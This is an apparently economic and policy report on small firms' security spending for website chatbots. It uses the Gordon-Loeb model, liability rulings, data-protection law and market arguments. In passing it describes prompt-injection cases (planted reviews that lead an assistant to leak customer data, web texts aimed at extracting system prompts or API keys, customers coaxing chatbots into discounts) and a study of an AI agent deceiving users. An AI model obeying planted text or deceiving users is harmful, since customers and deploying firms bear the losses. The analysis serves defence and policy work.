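Anyone can type a demand for a discount, and an owner who reads about a customer who talked a chatbot into 80% off can try the same thing that day. Cooperative testing might therefore explain an owner's confidence better in the first week than in the second year, when some customers will have made similar demands.

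Owners who try to attack their own software can also gain false confidence. Suppose an owner's 20 attempts all fail. If each attempt has the same independent chance *p* of success, the probability of 20 failures is (1 − *p*)²⁰. This stays above 5% until *p* reaches about 14%, so the test cannot rule out a success rate of one in ten. The owner's attempts are also likely to be cruder than a determined attacker's. Testing an indirect attack takes more effort, because the owner has to plant a review, wait for the software to copy it and then ask a question that retrieves it.

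### The belief that small firms are not targets

Many of the studies in *Unaware, Unfunded and Uneducated* suggest that smaller firms neglect cyber security because they think they are too small and unimportant to attract attackers. In one set of interviews, micro businesses thought that cyber threats would not affect them or could not harm them. Other firms undervalued their data. Chang and colleagues found that businesses with 6 to 10 staff were more likely than larger ones to rate the likelihood of attack as very low, although the statistical evidence was weak.

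Even an attack does not always change an owner's mind. In the Israeli interviews, one small manufacturer who had gone through a ransomware attack compared it to a war with terrorists, but did not want to bother with security because the firm's information was not secret and there would be "no harm".

Small firms report fewer attacks than larger ones. DSIT found that 42% of micro and 46% of small businesses had identified a breach or attack in the past year, compared with 65% of medium and 69% of large ones. DSIT cautions that smaller organisations may be worse at noticing attacks, which would explain some of the gap. The figures support an owner's belief that her small firm is a less likely target than a bank, but not a belief that nobody will attack it, since more than four in ten firms of its size had identified a breach or attack.

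With language models, an attacker may not need to choose a target. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* reports about 15,300 injection texts collected from live websites. One hidden text appeared on 11 domains. Some of the texts were written to make a model reveal its system prompt or API keys. Text like this can affect any model that reads the page, whether the model is run by a bank or a charity with four staff.

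The finding is directly relevant to an assistant that searches the web, but a chatbot that reads only its owner's pages will not encounter these texts unless somebody posts one there. The number of texts also does not show how many succeeded, or how many small deployers' models read one.

Direct attacks can come from ordinary customers as well as professional criminals. A customer who wants a cheaper order is already on the shop's website and has a reason to try manipulating its chatbot. An owner who pictures attackers as a distant gang looking for valuable data may overlook such customers, even though they are the most likely to try.

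### Waiting for a patch

People who use computers at work are used to updates fixing software flaws. An owner who expects an update to fix prompt injection may know about the risk but think it is temporary.

The UK's NCSC has warned about a technical version of this mistake. Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection* reports the agency's concern that many people put their systems at risk by comparing prompt injection with SQL injection, which developers can reliably prevent. The Record quotes David C, who wrote the warning, as saying that the remaining risk "cannot be fully mitigated with a product or appliance".

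These warnings show that security specialists have encountered the misunderstanding, but not how common it is among small deployers. An office manager who has never heard of SQL injection cannot compare prompt injection to it, though the developer or outside IT provider who advises her can. If that adviser treats prompt injection as something to fix in the next update, the manager will probably believe the adviser.

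An owner who does nothing except accept updates may become safer each year, because plugin makers fix flaws and newer models resist more attacks. But no update will restrict the shop's assistant to sending transcripts only to the address on the order, because another of the vendor's customers may have a good reason to send them elsewhere.

Delay is also poor evidence that an owner expects a patch. The businesses that told Ipsos they might introduce AI security practices within a year could be waiting for a technical solution, or could be busy. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with more than 20 leaders and specialists from industry, government and civil society. It notes that cost, limited capacity and the work of integrating a fix can delay or prevent its adoption. The paper mainly covers the security of the most advanced AI systems, but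 these obstacles are likely to be greater for a firm with no technical staff.

### Little feedback

People correct their estimates of risk when they see the results of attacks. In the Israeli survey, Chang and colleagues found that decision-makers whose firms had suffered a cyber attack rated a future attack as more likely than other decision-makers did. News of an attack on a similar business could have the same effect. But owners can learn this way only from attacks that somebody notices.

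A manipulated chatbot may give no sign that anything is wrong. The customer in the planted-review attack sees only a normal-looking answer, and an owner who reads every conversation could still miss the cause if the plugin keeps no record of what it retrieved.

*Are You Sure?* (2026) reports an experiment on whether people notice when an AI agent deceives them. About eight of the 303 participants (2.7%) correctly identified the deception. Experts in the task's subject were more susceptible than other participants. The researchers blame mistaken ideas of how agents work rather than carelessness. However, the participants were paid volunteers using an agent, and the researchers had designed the study to deceive them. An owner checking a chatbot's records for signs of trouble might do better, although few small firms have anyone assigned to do this.

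An owner learns little from a year in which she notices no manipulation if she would be unlikely to notice it. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that somebody will successfully manipulate her chatbot during the year, and that she would notice 10% of such cases. If she notices nothing, the chance that it happened anyway is, by Bayes' rule, (0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5), or about 47%, so her estimate should hardly change. If she would notice 90% of cases, noticing nothing should reduce her estimate to about 9%. An owner who is reassured by a year without noticed incidents is assuming, probably without realising it, that she would have noticed any manipulation.

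Small organisations may hear of few manipulation incidents either because successful attacks go unnoticed or because attacks are rare. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OWASP ranks prompt injection first despite a relatively low number of recorded incidents. Nobody has measured what share of successful manipulations against small deployers goes unnoticed, so the low count is not enough to determine whether owners underestimate the danger or specialists exaggerate it.

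Some kinds of manipulation are also hard to miss. The business whose chatbot offered 80% off found out when the customer placed an order. Owners are likely to learn about attacks that cost them money at the checkout, but much less likely to learn about attacks that disclose a customer's address. Their experience could therefore give them a fair idea of the risk of losing money this way but almost no idea of the risk of disclosing customer data.

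### Whether past breach costs justify low concern

Small firms do have experience of ordinary cyber attacks, and most have found them cheap. Ipsos asked organisations that had identified a breach or attack what the most disruptive one had cost. DSIT reports a median of £0 for micro and small businesses. Three-quarters put the cost at £190 or less, and about one in twenty put it at £4,000 or more. Since fewer than half of these businesses had identified any attack, only about 2% of all micro and small businesses reported losing £4,000 or more to a single incident that year.

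An owner could reasonably infer from these figures that a typical cyber attack will cost her little or nothing. If cyber security is one of her three urgent problems, giving it less attention than the other two is not irrational. But DSIT warns that the £0 median reflects how many organisations had no direct financial loss, "not that harms are negligible".

The figures are much less informative about a manipulated chatbot. Among businesses that could specify an attack, 69% named phishing as the most disruptive kind, and 72% needed no time to recover. Many of these incidents were failed attempts, so a successful manipulation is more fairly compared with attacks that had an outcome, such as lost data or money. For micro and small businesses, these attacks had a median cost of £560, and one in ten cost £10,000 or more. Those figures come from only 122 businesses, and the outcomes were mostly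 problems such as temporary loss of access to files.

The survey's list of attack types has no category for manipulating an AI feature. A firm whose chatbot was manipulated into giving a discount would have to report it under "other", if the respondent thought of it as a cyber attack at all. The cost figures are each organisation's estimates of its own losses, so if a shop's AI assistant sends a customer's address to a stranger who then harasses her, the shop may record a cost of £0.

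A median also does not reflect rare, expensive events. DSIT has stopped publishing average costs because a few very large losses could distort them. An owner who based her security budget on the median would spend nothing, no matter how large those losses were.

The owner of a chatbot that reads only public pages and has no tools has little reason to worry, because an attacker could gain little from it. The shop's owner cannot rely on the £0 median for the same reassurance, because most of the incidents behind it were phishing attempts. Those incidents don't show what a stranger could do with an assistant that can open every order and send email.

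## How much security a small firm has reason to buy

The owner of the twelve-person shop needs a budget for protecting an assistant that can open every order and send email, even though a typical cyber attack costs a small firm nothing. To set that budget, she has to compare the price of extra security with the losses it would prevent. *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) gave economists a standard way to make that comparison. According to *Extending Gordon-Loeb*, a UMBC course assignment, the Better Business Bureau recommended in 2017 that small businesses consider using the Gordon-Loeb model.

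### The Gordon-Loeb model

Gordon and Loeb describe a firm that decides once, for a single period, how much extra security to buy for one set of information, such as a customer list. Their model uses four quantities:

- *v* is the breach probability, the chance that an attack succeeds if the firm buys no extra security.
- *L* is the loss. Gordon and Loeb define it as the money a breach would cost multiplied by the chance that anybody attempts one. The example below treats an attempt during the year as certain, so *L* is simply the cost of a breach.
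- *z* is the amount the firm spends on extra security.
- *S*(*z*, *v*) is the breach probability that remains after the firm has spent *z*.

They assume that every extra pound lowers the breach probability by less than the pound before it, and that no finite sum lowers it to zero. One family of functions that behaves this way is

*S*(*z*, *v*) = *v* / (*αz* + 1)ᵝ

where *α* and *β* measure how well security spending works. The derivation is simplest with *β* = 1. The firm's expected cost for the year is then the loss it still risks plus what it has spent:

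*vL* / (*αz* + 1) + *z*

One more pound of spending reduces the expected loss by *αvL* / (*αz* + 1)². The firm should keep spending until that saving has fallen to exactly one pound, which happens when (*αz* + 1)² = *αvL*. Solving for *z* gives the best spend:

*z* = (√(*αvL*) − 1) / *α*

If *αvL* is 1 or less, even the first pound saves no more than a pound, and the best spend is zero.

### Three answers for one shop

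Nobody has measured these quantities for a small firm's chatbot, so the inputs are illustrative. Suppose there is a 10% chance (*v* = 0.10) that somebody manipulates the shop's assistant and causes serious harm this year, that the shop would lose £40,000 if it happened, and that *α* is 0.001 per pound. Spending £1,000 then halves the breach probability, and spending £3,000 cuts it to a quarter of its original level.

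| | *v* | *L* | *αvL* | Best spend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The shop's own loss | 0.10 | £40,000 | 4 | £1,000 |
| The shop's own loss, if the owner believes *v* is 0.02 | 0.02 | £40,000 | 0.8 | £0 |
| The shop's loss plus £120,000 borne by customers | 0.10 | £160,000 | 16 | £3,000 |

An owner who believes the chance is 2% calculates that the first pound she spent on security would save her only 80p, so she buys none. She has calculated correctly from a wrong estimate, and she would make the same decision with any estimate below 2.5%.

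The £120,000 that customers lose might include the cost of moving house after a stranger gets their address, or money taken by a fraudster who knows what they ordered. The shop has no financial reason to count these losses unless it has to pay for them. The next table shows the yearly cost of each level of spending when the true breach probability is 10%.

| Spending | Breach probability | Shop's expected loss plus spending | Customers' expected loss | Everyone together |
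|---|---|---|---|---|
| £0 | 10% | £4,000 | £12,000 | £16,000 |
| £1,000 | 5% | £3,000 | £6,000 | £9,000 |
| £3,000 | 2.5% | £4,000 | £3,000 | £7,000 |

The owner who spends nothing is worse off because her estimate is wrong. If she corrected it, she would spend £1,000, which would leave the shop £1,000 a year better off on average and halve her customers' risk.

An owner who already spends £1,000 on security has good reason not to spend £3,000. The increase would save her customers £3,000 but cost the shop a net £1,000, leaving it no better off than if it had bought no security at all. Advice about prompt injection won't persuade her to spend more, because the extra security isn't worth it to her. That would take a law, a contract or a customer's demand that makes the shop bear more of the loss.

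Making the shop pay for everything would not be enough if its owner still underestimated the danger. If *L* were £160,000 and she believed *v* was 0.02, she would spend about £790, far below £3,000. A government that wants small firms to protect their customers therefore has to correct their estimates as well as make them liable.

Gordon and Loeb left losses to outsiders out of their model and suggested studying them in further work. Lelarge (2012), in *Coordination in Network Security Games*, added one such loss, the harm done when an insecure computer infects others on the same network. Each firm that protects itself also protects the rest, and when every firm decides for itself, they buy too little security overall. The shop's customers are in a weaker position than the firms in such a network, because they have no part in the decision and cannot see how the assistant is set up.

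### The 37% limit

The shop's best spend of £1,000 is a quarter of its £4,000 expected loss (*vL*). Gordon and Loeb show that when *β* = 1, the best spend is never more than a quarter of the expected loss, whatever the value of *α*. The shop would spend less if security worked much better than assumed, because it would need less, or much worse, because less would be worth buying. As *β* increases, the limit of (*β* / (*β* + 1))^(*β* + 1) rises towards 1/e, or about 37%. Gordon and Loeb prove the same 37% limit for a second family of functions, *S* = *v*^(*αz* + 1). With either family, the shop should never spend more than about £1,470.

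Lelarge proved that the limit holds more widely, whenever each further pound removes at most the same percentage of the remaining risk as the pound before. This is roughly true of a firm that can choose from many independent protections, each cutting the risk by some fixed proportion, and buys the best value first.

Gordon and Loeb's limit fails when the last pounds spent reduce the risk most. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson considered threats that a firm can remove completely by spending enough, and constructed a case that meets all of Gordon and Loeb's conditions but in which the best spend approaches 50% of the expected loss. Relaxing one technical condition on the smoothness of the curve relating spending to risk brings the best spend close to 100%.

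Small deployers may well face decisions of this kind. Suppose a developer would charge £3,500 to rebuild the shop's order lookup so that nobody could misuse it, and doing half the job would achieve nothing. If the rebuild removed the whole £4,000 expected loss, it would be worth buying even though it costs 88% of that loss. The 37% figure is therefore a poor rule for setting a budget. Willemson also points out that there is no reason to think either of the original families describes any real defence.

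In Gordon and Loeb's second family of breach probability functions, with a loss of $400,000 and an *α* of 0.00001, the best spend is zero when the breach probability is below about 10%. It is zero again above about 70%, because the information is then too hard to protect for the spending to be worthwhile. This second result suits language models. If determined visitors will get past any filter the shop can afford, money spent on a slightly better filter is wasted.

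The shop's owner can also reduce the loss from a successful attack, an option the model leaves out because it treats the loss as fixed. If limiting what the assistant can look up and where it can send email reduces *L* from £40,000 to £10,000, then *αvL* falls to 1 and she has no reason to spend anything more on making attacks less likely. An hour spent changing settings could be worth more than the £1,000 budget.

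The Gordon-Loeb model also leaves out timing. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) notes that the original is static, with constant inputs, and extends it to attacks that arrive in bursts. A trick that works on one shop's chatbot can spread among bargain hunters within days, so a single yearly probability may describe the danger poorly.

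The illustrative loss of £40,000 is also high compared with what firms report losing. DSIT found that 3% of UK businesses had been victims of a cyber crime other than phishing in the past year. The median cost was £250, and the costliest tenth of cases came to £5,000 or more. About 3%, including some of the same businesses, had suffered fraud that resulted from a cyber breach, and the costliest tenth of those cases came to £12,000 or more. With *v* and *α* as above, the shop should buy security only if its loss would exceed £10,000. A firm whose chatbot could do no more damage than an ordinary cyber crime is therefore probably right to use only free measures, at least as far as its own losses go.

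### Fixed costs

Gordon and Loeb assume that a firm can buy security one pound at a time. They justify this by assuming that the firm already has some security in place, such as an IT officer who can spend a few more hours on it, and they say that their 37% limit depends on this assumption. Very few small firms have such a person. Before a small firm can improve anything, somebody has to find out which plugin it uses, what the assistant can open and who can change it.

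Suppose a consultant charges £1,200 for that first step, which does not reduce the risk by itself. In the table, the shop gained £1,000 from spending the right amount, the difference between £4,000 and £3,000. The fee exceeds this gain, so a perfectly informed owner would now do best to buy nothing. Her customers would still want her to go ahead. Counting their losses, the gain from the best spend is £9,000, well above the fee.

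The same fee would hardly affect a bigger firm. With £400,000 at stake and the same *v*, its gain before the fee would be about £28,000. That is probably too high, because a bigger firm has more systems to protect, so each pound spent on security achieves less. But even if *α* were only a tenth as large, the gain would be £10,000.

A small firm can therefore have good reason to spend nothing on security even though it faces the same chance of attack as a large one and understands the risk equally well. Lowering the fixed cost would change its decision. A plugin maker would do part of the consultant's work once for all its customers if it published a clear list of what each setting allows. An accountant or trade body that already advises many similar shops could do the same.

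### Liability for what a chatbot says

Courts can make a firm pay for losses it causes its customers. *Cybersecurity Investment Guidance*, another extension of the Gordon-Loeb model, uses legal cases to estimate how large outsiders' losses are and how much of them the law makes firms pay. For chatbots, there are only a few cases to estimate from.

The best-known case about a chatbot's error, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), involved a small sum. The passenger had paid C$1,630.36 for two flights that would have cost C$979.48 at the bereavement rate. The Civil Resolution Tribunal awarded the difference plus interest and fees, a total of C$812.02. A small firm that expected one such claim a year would have little reason to change its security budget.

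The tribunal's reasoning matters more than the sum it awarded. It found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, meaning that the airline had not taken reasonable care over what it told a customer and that the customer had reasonably relied on it. Air Canada argued that the correct policy was on another page of its website, but the tribunal said customers should not have to check one part of a website against another.

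Most people who manipulate a chatbot themselves would probably fail to show that they reasonably relied on its answer. A customer who has spent an hour persuading a chatbot to offer 80% off can hardly claim to have been innocently misled. An honest customer who gets a false answer because a stranger planted text in a review has a much stronger claim, and the dispute would then be about whether the shop had taken reasonable care.

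Hinojosa reaches a similar conclusion through the law of agency, under which somebody who appears to have authority to speak for a business can bind it. Hinojosa argues that courts can apply this old principle to chatbots without new statutes, and that businesses "must invest in oversight and meaningful safeguards". But apparent authority also depends on what the customer could reasonably believe, and few people believe that a shop has authorised its website assistant to take most of the price off a product.

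A German court went further in May 2026. Aesthetify, a company offering cosmetic treatments, had a chatbot on its website that answered patients' questions and booked appointments. When asked, the chatbot said the company's two managing directors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. Neither was, and the company had never claimed this on its website. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued and later published the judgment.

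Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, that a contractor had built it, and that the contractor had trained it only on accurate texts. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm rejected these arguments. It treated the chatbot as a technical means the company used to communicate with patients, and held the company responsible for the contractor's work too. The judges added that Aesthetify should have expected patients to ask about qualifications. They also noted that, after a complaint, the company had easily fixed the problem by adding an instruction to the prompt and a filter that blocked the German word for a medical specialist. They thought it could reasonably have done this before launch.

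That last point matters to a small deployer because the cheaper a safeguard is, the harder it is to explain to a court why it was missing.

The court ordered Aesthetify to stop making the claims and to pay €260 for the association's warning letter plus the costs of the case. Each culpable repetition carries a fine of up to €250,000. Aesthetify could have avoided most of this, because the association had first asked only for the €260 and a signed promise, backed by a penalty, not to repeat the claims. Aesthetify fixed the chatbot within days but did not sign or pay.

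The ruling does not settle whether a company is liable for what its chatbot says after direct prompt injection. The questions put to Aesthetify's chatbot were neutral, and the judges expressly left open whether a company is also liable for false statements that a user provokes with loaded questions. The judgment was not final as of June 2026, because the court allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, according to a case summary by the law firm CMS, *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026).

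Later the same month, a Munich court held a search engine operator directly liable for untrue statements about companies in its AI-generated overviews (LG München I, 2026). It regarded the overviews as the operator's own content rather than as search results. Although the defendant was very different from a twelve-person shop, the judgment takes the same line as the one from Hamm, that whoever offers a system to the public is responsible for its output.

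DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) suggests that courts may in effect be moving towards strict liability, under which a company pays however careful it was. The Hamm ruling fits this better than the Canadian one, in which the tribunal found that Air Canada had been careless. The law firm knew of no similar decision in the United States by June 2026. But California has passed a law, AB 316, that bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a civil claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still dispute causation and argue that the harm was unforeseeable or partly somebody else's fault.

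All these cases concern false statements. The largest loss in the shop's example, a customer's address in a stranger's hands, falls under different rules.

### Data protection and product rules

Article 32 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations that handle personal data to take security measures appropriate to the risk. UK law contains the same duty. Neither exempts small firms, although both let an organisation take the cost of a measure into account. A shop with a chatbot decides why and how its customers' data is used, so it keeps this duty even if a vendor runs the chatbot. The shop may use only vendors that offer sufficient guarantees about security.

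If the assistant emailed a customer's order to a stranger, the shop would have to tell the regulator within 72 hours of finding out, unless harm to the customer was unlikely. It would also have to tell the customer if the risk to her was high. She could claim compensation, including for distress. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case against Bulgaria's tax agency, that a well-founded fear that personal data will be misused can count as damage, and that the organisation has to prove its security was appropriate.

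These rules make the shop bear some of the customers' £120,000 loss, but far from all of it. A customer cannot claim for a disclosure that nobody noticed, and many who do find out will not sue over a modest sum. If the shop bore half of the £120,000, its own *L* would be £100,000 and its best spend about £2,160. Fines could add to the shop's loss. The GDPR's ceiling for a breach of Article 32 is €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but regulators have to keep fines proportionate, so the ceiling is a poor guide to what a twelve-person shop would pay.

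The EU's Cyber Resilience Act applies to companies that sell software and connected devices, so it doesn't cover a shop that merely runs an assistant on its own website. A small firm that sells a chatbot plugin in the EU usually counts as a manufacturer. As adopted in 2024, the act requires manufacturers to report actively exploited flaws from 11 September 2026 and to meet its main security requirements from 11 December 2027. It exempts firms with fewer than 50 staff and modest turnover from fines for missing the first, 24-hour reporting deadline. Deployers should benefit indirectly because plugin makers will have to fix flaws for years after a sale, but the act largely excludes chatbots that vendors run purely as online services.

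The EU's AI Act sets cyber security requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and for suppliers of general-purpose models that the act classes as posing systemic risk, broadly the most powerful ones. A shop that runs a customer service assistant on another company's model falls into neither group, so the European Commission's November 2025 proposal to postpone the high-risk rules does not affect it. The duty most likely to affect the shop is to make sure people know they are talking to a machine, which applies from 2 August 2026 under the act as adopted. This duty falls on the system's provider, which can be a firm that builds an assistant and runs it under its own name. A notice above the chat window would satisfy the rule but would not make the assistant harder to manipulate.

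### Insurance

The calculation so far treats a certain loss of £4,000 and a 10% chance of losing £40,000 as equally bad. Gordon and Loeb think this is reasonable for moderate losses, and say that a firm that dislikes risk should spend more. Losing £40,000 may close a shop with £30,000 in the bank, so its owner has good reason to buy insurance. DSIT found that 47% of UK businesses had some form of cyber insurance, as did 55% of those with 10 to 49 staff.

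Insurance that covers customers' claims also makes it more likely that customers are paid if the shop cannot afford to compensate them. A limited company can lose only what it owns, so if a court orders an uninsured shop to pay £120,000, its customers may receive only a fraction of that. An owner who knows this has less reason to prevent the loss.

But insurance can also discourage prevention. If a policy paid three-quarters of the shop's £40,000 loss and the premium did not depend on its security, the shop would bear only £10,000, *αvL* would be 1 and its best spend on security would fall from £1,000 to zero. An insurer can restore the incentive by making cover, or a lower premium, conditional on the firm limiting what its assistant can do. To set such terms, the insurer has to ask about the assistant on its application form, not only about backups and passwords.

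The owner also needs to check what the policy covers. Cyber policies often define an insured event as unauthorised access to a computer system or a failure of its security. A customer who persuades a chatbot to offer a discount has used it as the shop invited customers to, so an insurer could argue that no insured event took place. General liability policies may not cover the loss either. Since January 2026, insurers in the United States have been able to exclude claims arising from generative AI by adding standard wording from Verisk, a company that drafts policy forms. An owner who cuts back on security because she wrongly believes she is insured will, like the over-optimistic owner, have to bear any loss herself.

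## Whether competition lowers or raises security spending

The shop's £1,000 budget did not account for other shops. The best budget changes if a rival can launch an assistant sooner, or win customers by proving that its assistant is safe. Economists have argued both that competition makes firms spend less on security and that it makes them spend more.

The argument that competition lowers spending has four premises:

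- A firm that releases a product early wins customers from its rivals.
- Security work delays the release.
- Buyers cannot tell a secure product from an insecure one.
- The harm from poor security comes later, or falls on somebody else.

If all four are true, a careful firm loses sales now and gets no credit for its care. But they are not equally true of small firms that add a chatbot.

### The race to release

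In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), Anderson explained why software companies release early. A program with many users attracts more users and more companies that make add-ons for it. Switching programs is expensive, and extra copies cost almost nothing to make. Such markets tend to end up with one dominant firm, so arriving early can matter more than being secure. Anderson considered the attitude "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" perfectly rational in these markets.

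A shop has little to gain from releasing an assistant before its rivals do. Customers don't choose a shop because other people use its chatbot, and they can switch to a rival's in seconds. Answering questions at midnight may bring in some extra orders, but a rival that installs the same plugin a month later will get the same benefit. A small firm that sells a chatbot plugin has more reason to hurry, because each website that installs it has to write instructions and upload documents, and would have to redo much of that work to switch. Vendors are therefore probably under more pressure to release early than deployers, who then install whatever the vendors released.

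Organisations can feel they are in a race even when being early brings them little. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, many of the 25 security practitioners described economic pressure to adopt language models. One engineer called it "immense" and said there was "no turning back now". Some argued that defenders had to keep up with attackers who already used the technology. Most of the practitioners worried about relying on it too much, so they knew that adopting it carried risk. The researchers fear that the pressure will lead organisations to adopt language models before adequate safeguards are in place.

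But these practitioners were discussing tools for their own security work, and the study does not report that anyone's employer had cut security spending to compete. They were also volunteers who already used language models, and only one worked in an organisation with fewer than 50 staff. Many small firms probably feel no such pressure, since nearly half of UK businesses told DSIT that AI was not relevant to them.

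### The cost of delay

In the Gordon-Loeb model, the shop should stop at £1,000 because the last pound saves it exactly one pound in expected losses. Now suppose that every pound of security work also delays the launch by enough to lose the shop a pound of profit. Each pound of security then costs the shop two pounds and has to save it two. With *αvL* = 4 as before, the shop should stop when

4 / (*αz* + 1)² = 2

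This gives *αz* + 1 = √2, so the best spend falls from £1,000 to about £414. The breach probability rises from 5% to about 7%, and the customers' expected loss rises from £6,000 to almost £8,500. If each pound of security cost the shop £3 in profit, the best spend would be zero.

Competition affects whether a delayed sale is lost. A customer who has to wait a month may still buy if there is no other shop, but will probably have bought elsewhere if there are ten.

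For the twelve-person shop, it is probably too pessimistic to assume that every pound spent on security loses a pound of profit. If the assistant would bring in £100 of extra profit a week, £1,000 of security work would have to delay the launch by ten weeks to lose that much, but £1,000 buys only a few days of a consultant's time. The owner can also launch an assistant that only answers questions from the shop's product descriptions, and add order lookup once somebody has checked it. That assumption could be realistic for a small software firm that will lose a large contract if its product has no AI feature by the end of the month.

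Releasing early and repairing later can also benefit customers. *Sell First Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2006) models a software company that can release a product with bugs and patch it afterwards. A company that invests more in patching can enter the market earlier. A patch costs about the same to produce for a thousand customers as for a million, so a larger market gives the company more reason to release a buggier product and fix it later. In the model, a monopolist releases a product with fewer bugs than would be best for society, but releases it too late.

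The model assumes that the company can repair what it sold, which is not true of leaked data. A shop owner can switch off a dangerous tool within minutes of learning about it, but she cannot undo the disclosure of a customer's address to a stranger.

Security can also reduce sales by making a product less convenient. Anderson argues that Microsoft released Windows with weak security partly because strict controls would have made work harder for the developers whose programs attracted users. If the shop made customers log in before its assistant would look up an order, some would telephone instead. Unlike a delayed launch, this inconvenience would last for as long as the shop required the login.

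### The market for lemons

The seller of a used car usually knows whether it is good, but the buyer usually doesn't. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, showed that this difference in knowledge can drive good cars off the market. Anderson gives the example of 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones, or lemons, worth $1,000 each. A buyer with an even chance of getting either will pay $2,000. Nobody will sell a good car for that, so only lemons remain on sale, and once buyers notice, the price falls to $1,000. Anderson uses the same argument to explain why bad security products tend to drive out good ones.

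The same could happen with chatbot plugins. Suppose a careful maker, whose software keeps customer reviews apart from the shop's instructions, needs £30 a month from each customer to cover its costs, and a careless maker needs £20. Shops would pay £35 for the careful maker's plugin and £22 for the careless maker's if they could tell them apart. Because they can't, they will pay £28.50 for either if half the plugins on sale come from careful makers, and the careful maker will lose money on every customer.

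If precautions cost less, so that a careful maker needed only £27, the maker could stay in business. It would still earn more by being careless, because no shop would notice, but a small saving would give it little temptation. Keeping reviews separate from instructions mostly requires one change to the code, which costs very little per customer once thousands of websites share it. Competition is more likely to eliminate protections that cost money every month, such as testing the plugin against new attacks.

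Grigg (2008), in *The Market for Silver Bullets*, objects that sellers of security may know no more than buyers do. In Grigg's example, the owner of a burglar alarm can check that it switches on, but not whether it reduces burglaries. Hiring one burglar to test it would reveal little about what the next one might try. Grigg concludes that neither side knows enough to make a rational decision, so firms copy each other's "best practices".

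Some plugin makers may not know how secure their products are, whereas the lemons model assumes that sellers do. The maker of the most widely used plugin fixed its handling of conversation history only after Kaya and colleagues contacted it, which suggests that it hadn't known about the flaw. A rule that made sellers publish their test results would help buyers if sellers already know how easily outsiders can manipulate their chatbots. Otherwise, somebody has to do the testing first.

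Buyers may also ignore available information. Marti (2024) matched records of data breaches with the technology products that healthcare providers used. The providers hardly responded when vulnerabilities in a product became known. They relied on their purchasing groups or followed local market leaders, even though the choice of product affected their risk of a breach. A shop with no IT staff is unlikely to research its chatbot more carefully than a hospital researches its records system.

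The shop's own customers know even less. They can see whether the assistant answers quickly, but not which orders it can open.

### Harm that falls on somebody else

A chatbot that gives away discounts soon hurts the shop itself, but most of the harm from a leaked address falls on the customer.

Anderson cites a survey of cash machine fraud under different liability rules. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, customers had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks there grew careless and eventually had epidemics of fraud, while American banks had much less fraud and spent less on security. The countries may have differed in other ways, but the comparison suggests that who pays for a failure can matter more than how much a firm spends on security.

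Competition makes it harder for a firm to protect outsiders voluntarily. If a shop spent £3,000 on security to protect its customers, a rival that spent only £1,000 could charge lower prices, and shoppers would not know why. A legal duty on both shops would remove the rival's advantage, provided somebody enforced it.

### Buyers who ask for proof

The opposite argument is that competition rewards security when buyers can see it. Akerlof expected markets to develop guarantees, brand names and certificates for this purpose. The UK's Cyber Essentials certificate covers five basic protections: firewalls, secure settings, software updates, access control and malware protection. DSIT found that the share of firms holding it rose in a year from 5% to 12% among those with 10 to 49 staff, and from 21% to 35% among large firms.

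Some survey interviewees said that clients had asked for certification, while others feared that too much security would make them less competitive. Both can be right, depending on their market. A small consultancy that handles documents for large companies may lose work without a certificate, because nearly half of large firms formally review the risks from their immediate suppliers. Customers of a shop that sells to the public are unlikely to ask for one.

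Over the same year, however, the share of small firms assessing their cyber security risks fell. The two trends fit better with firms getting certified in response to clients than mainly out of growing concern about attacks, which would probably have made risk assessments more common too. The survey can't prove this explanation.

Client demand can change the shop's calculation as much as delay does. Suppose a firm has the same figures as the shop, but its clients reward security, so each pound it spends brings in 50p of extra profit. Each pound of security then costs the firm only 50p net, and its best spend rises from £1,000 to about £1,830. If each pound brought in a pound or more, the firm should keep spending for as long as that return lasted, even if it expected no attacks.

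Most firms with reasonable basic security do not advertise it through certification. DSIT found that 24% of UK businesses reported controls in all five Cyber Essentials areas, but only 5% held the certificate. Many firms may not know the scheme exists, since only 17% of businesses recognised its name.

A certificate also has to measure the right thing. Grigg draws on the economist Michael Spence, who studied how qualifications help employers choose between job applicants. A qualification separates good applicants from bad ones only if it is easier for good applicants to earn. Cyber Essentials can separate firms that install updates from firms that don't, because the second group has to do more work to pass. But two shops with equally well-kept laptops would find it equally easy to pass, even if one had an assistant that emailed order details to anybody who asked. The certificate therefore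 gives a buyer almost no information about the assistant.

A certificate designed for chatbots might have another weakness, because the company under test usually pays the tester. Anderson criticised the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products, because vendors could shop around for the most lenient evaluator. He had been involved in about half a dozen disputed evaluations and found none of them satisfactory. An insurer would have more reason to test strictly, because it pays when the product fails. Grigg doubts that standard tests work well even then, because attackers adapt and look for whatever the tests leave out. Attackers can do this especially easily with prompt injections, which they can reword in seconds.

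Firms may also protect themselves because they fear losing customers to rivals after a breach. *Understanding the relationship between data breaches and hospital advertising expenditures* (2019) found that US hospitals spent 64% more on advertising after a breach than similar hospitals, possibly to avoid losing patients. The estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 7% to 252%. There is also evidence that, over three years, repeated breaches reduced visits to hospitals in competitive markets but not to those with little competition.

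US hospitals have to tell patients about breaches, so patients could react. A shop's customers could punish it for a leak only if they had heard about it.

### What happens in real markets

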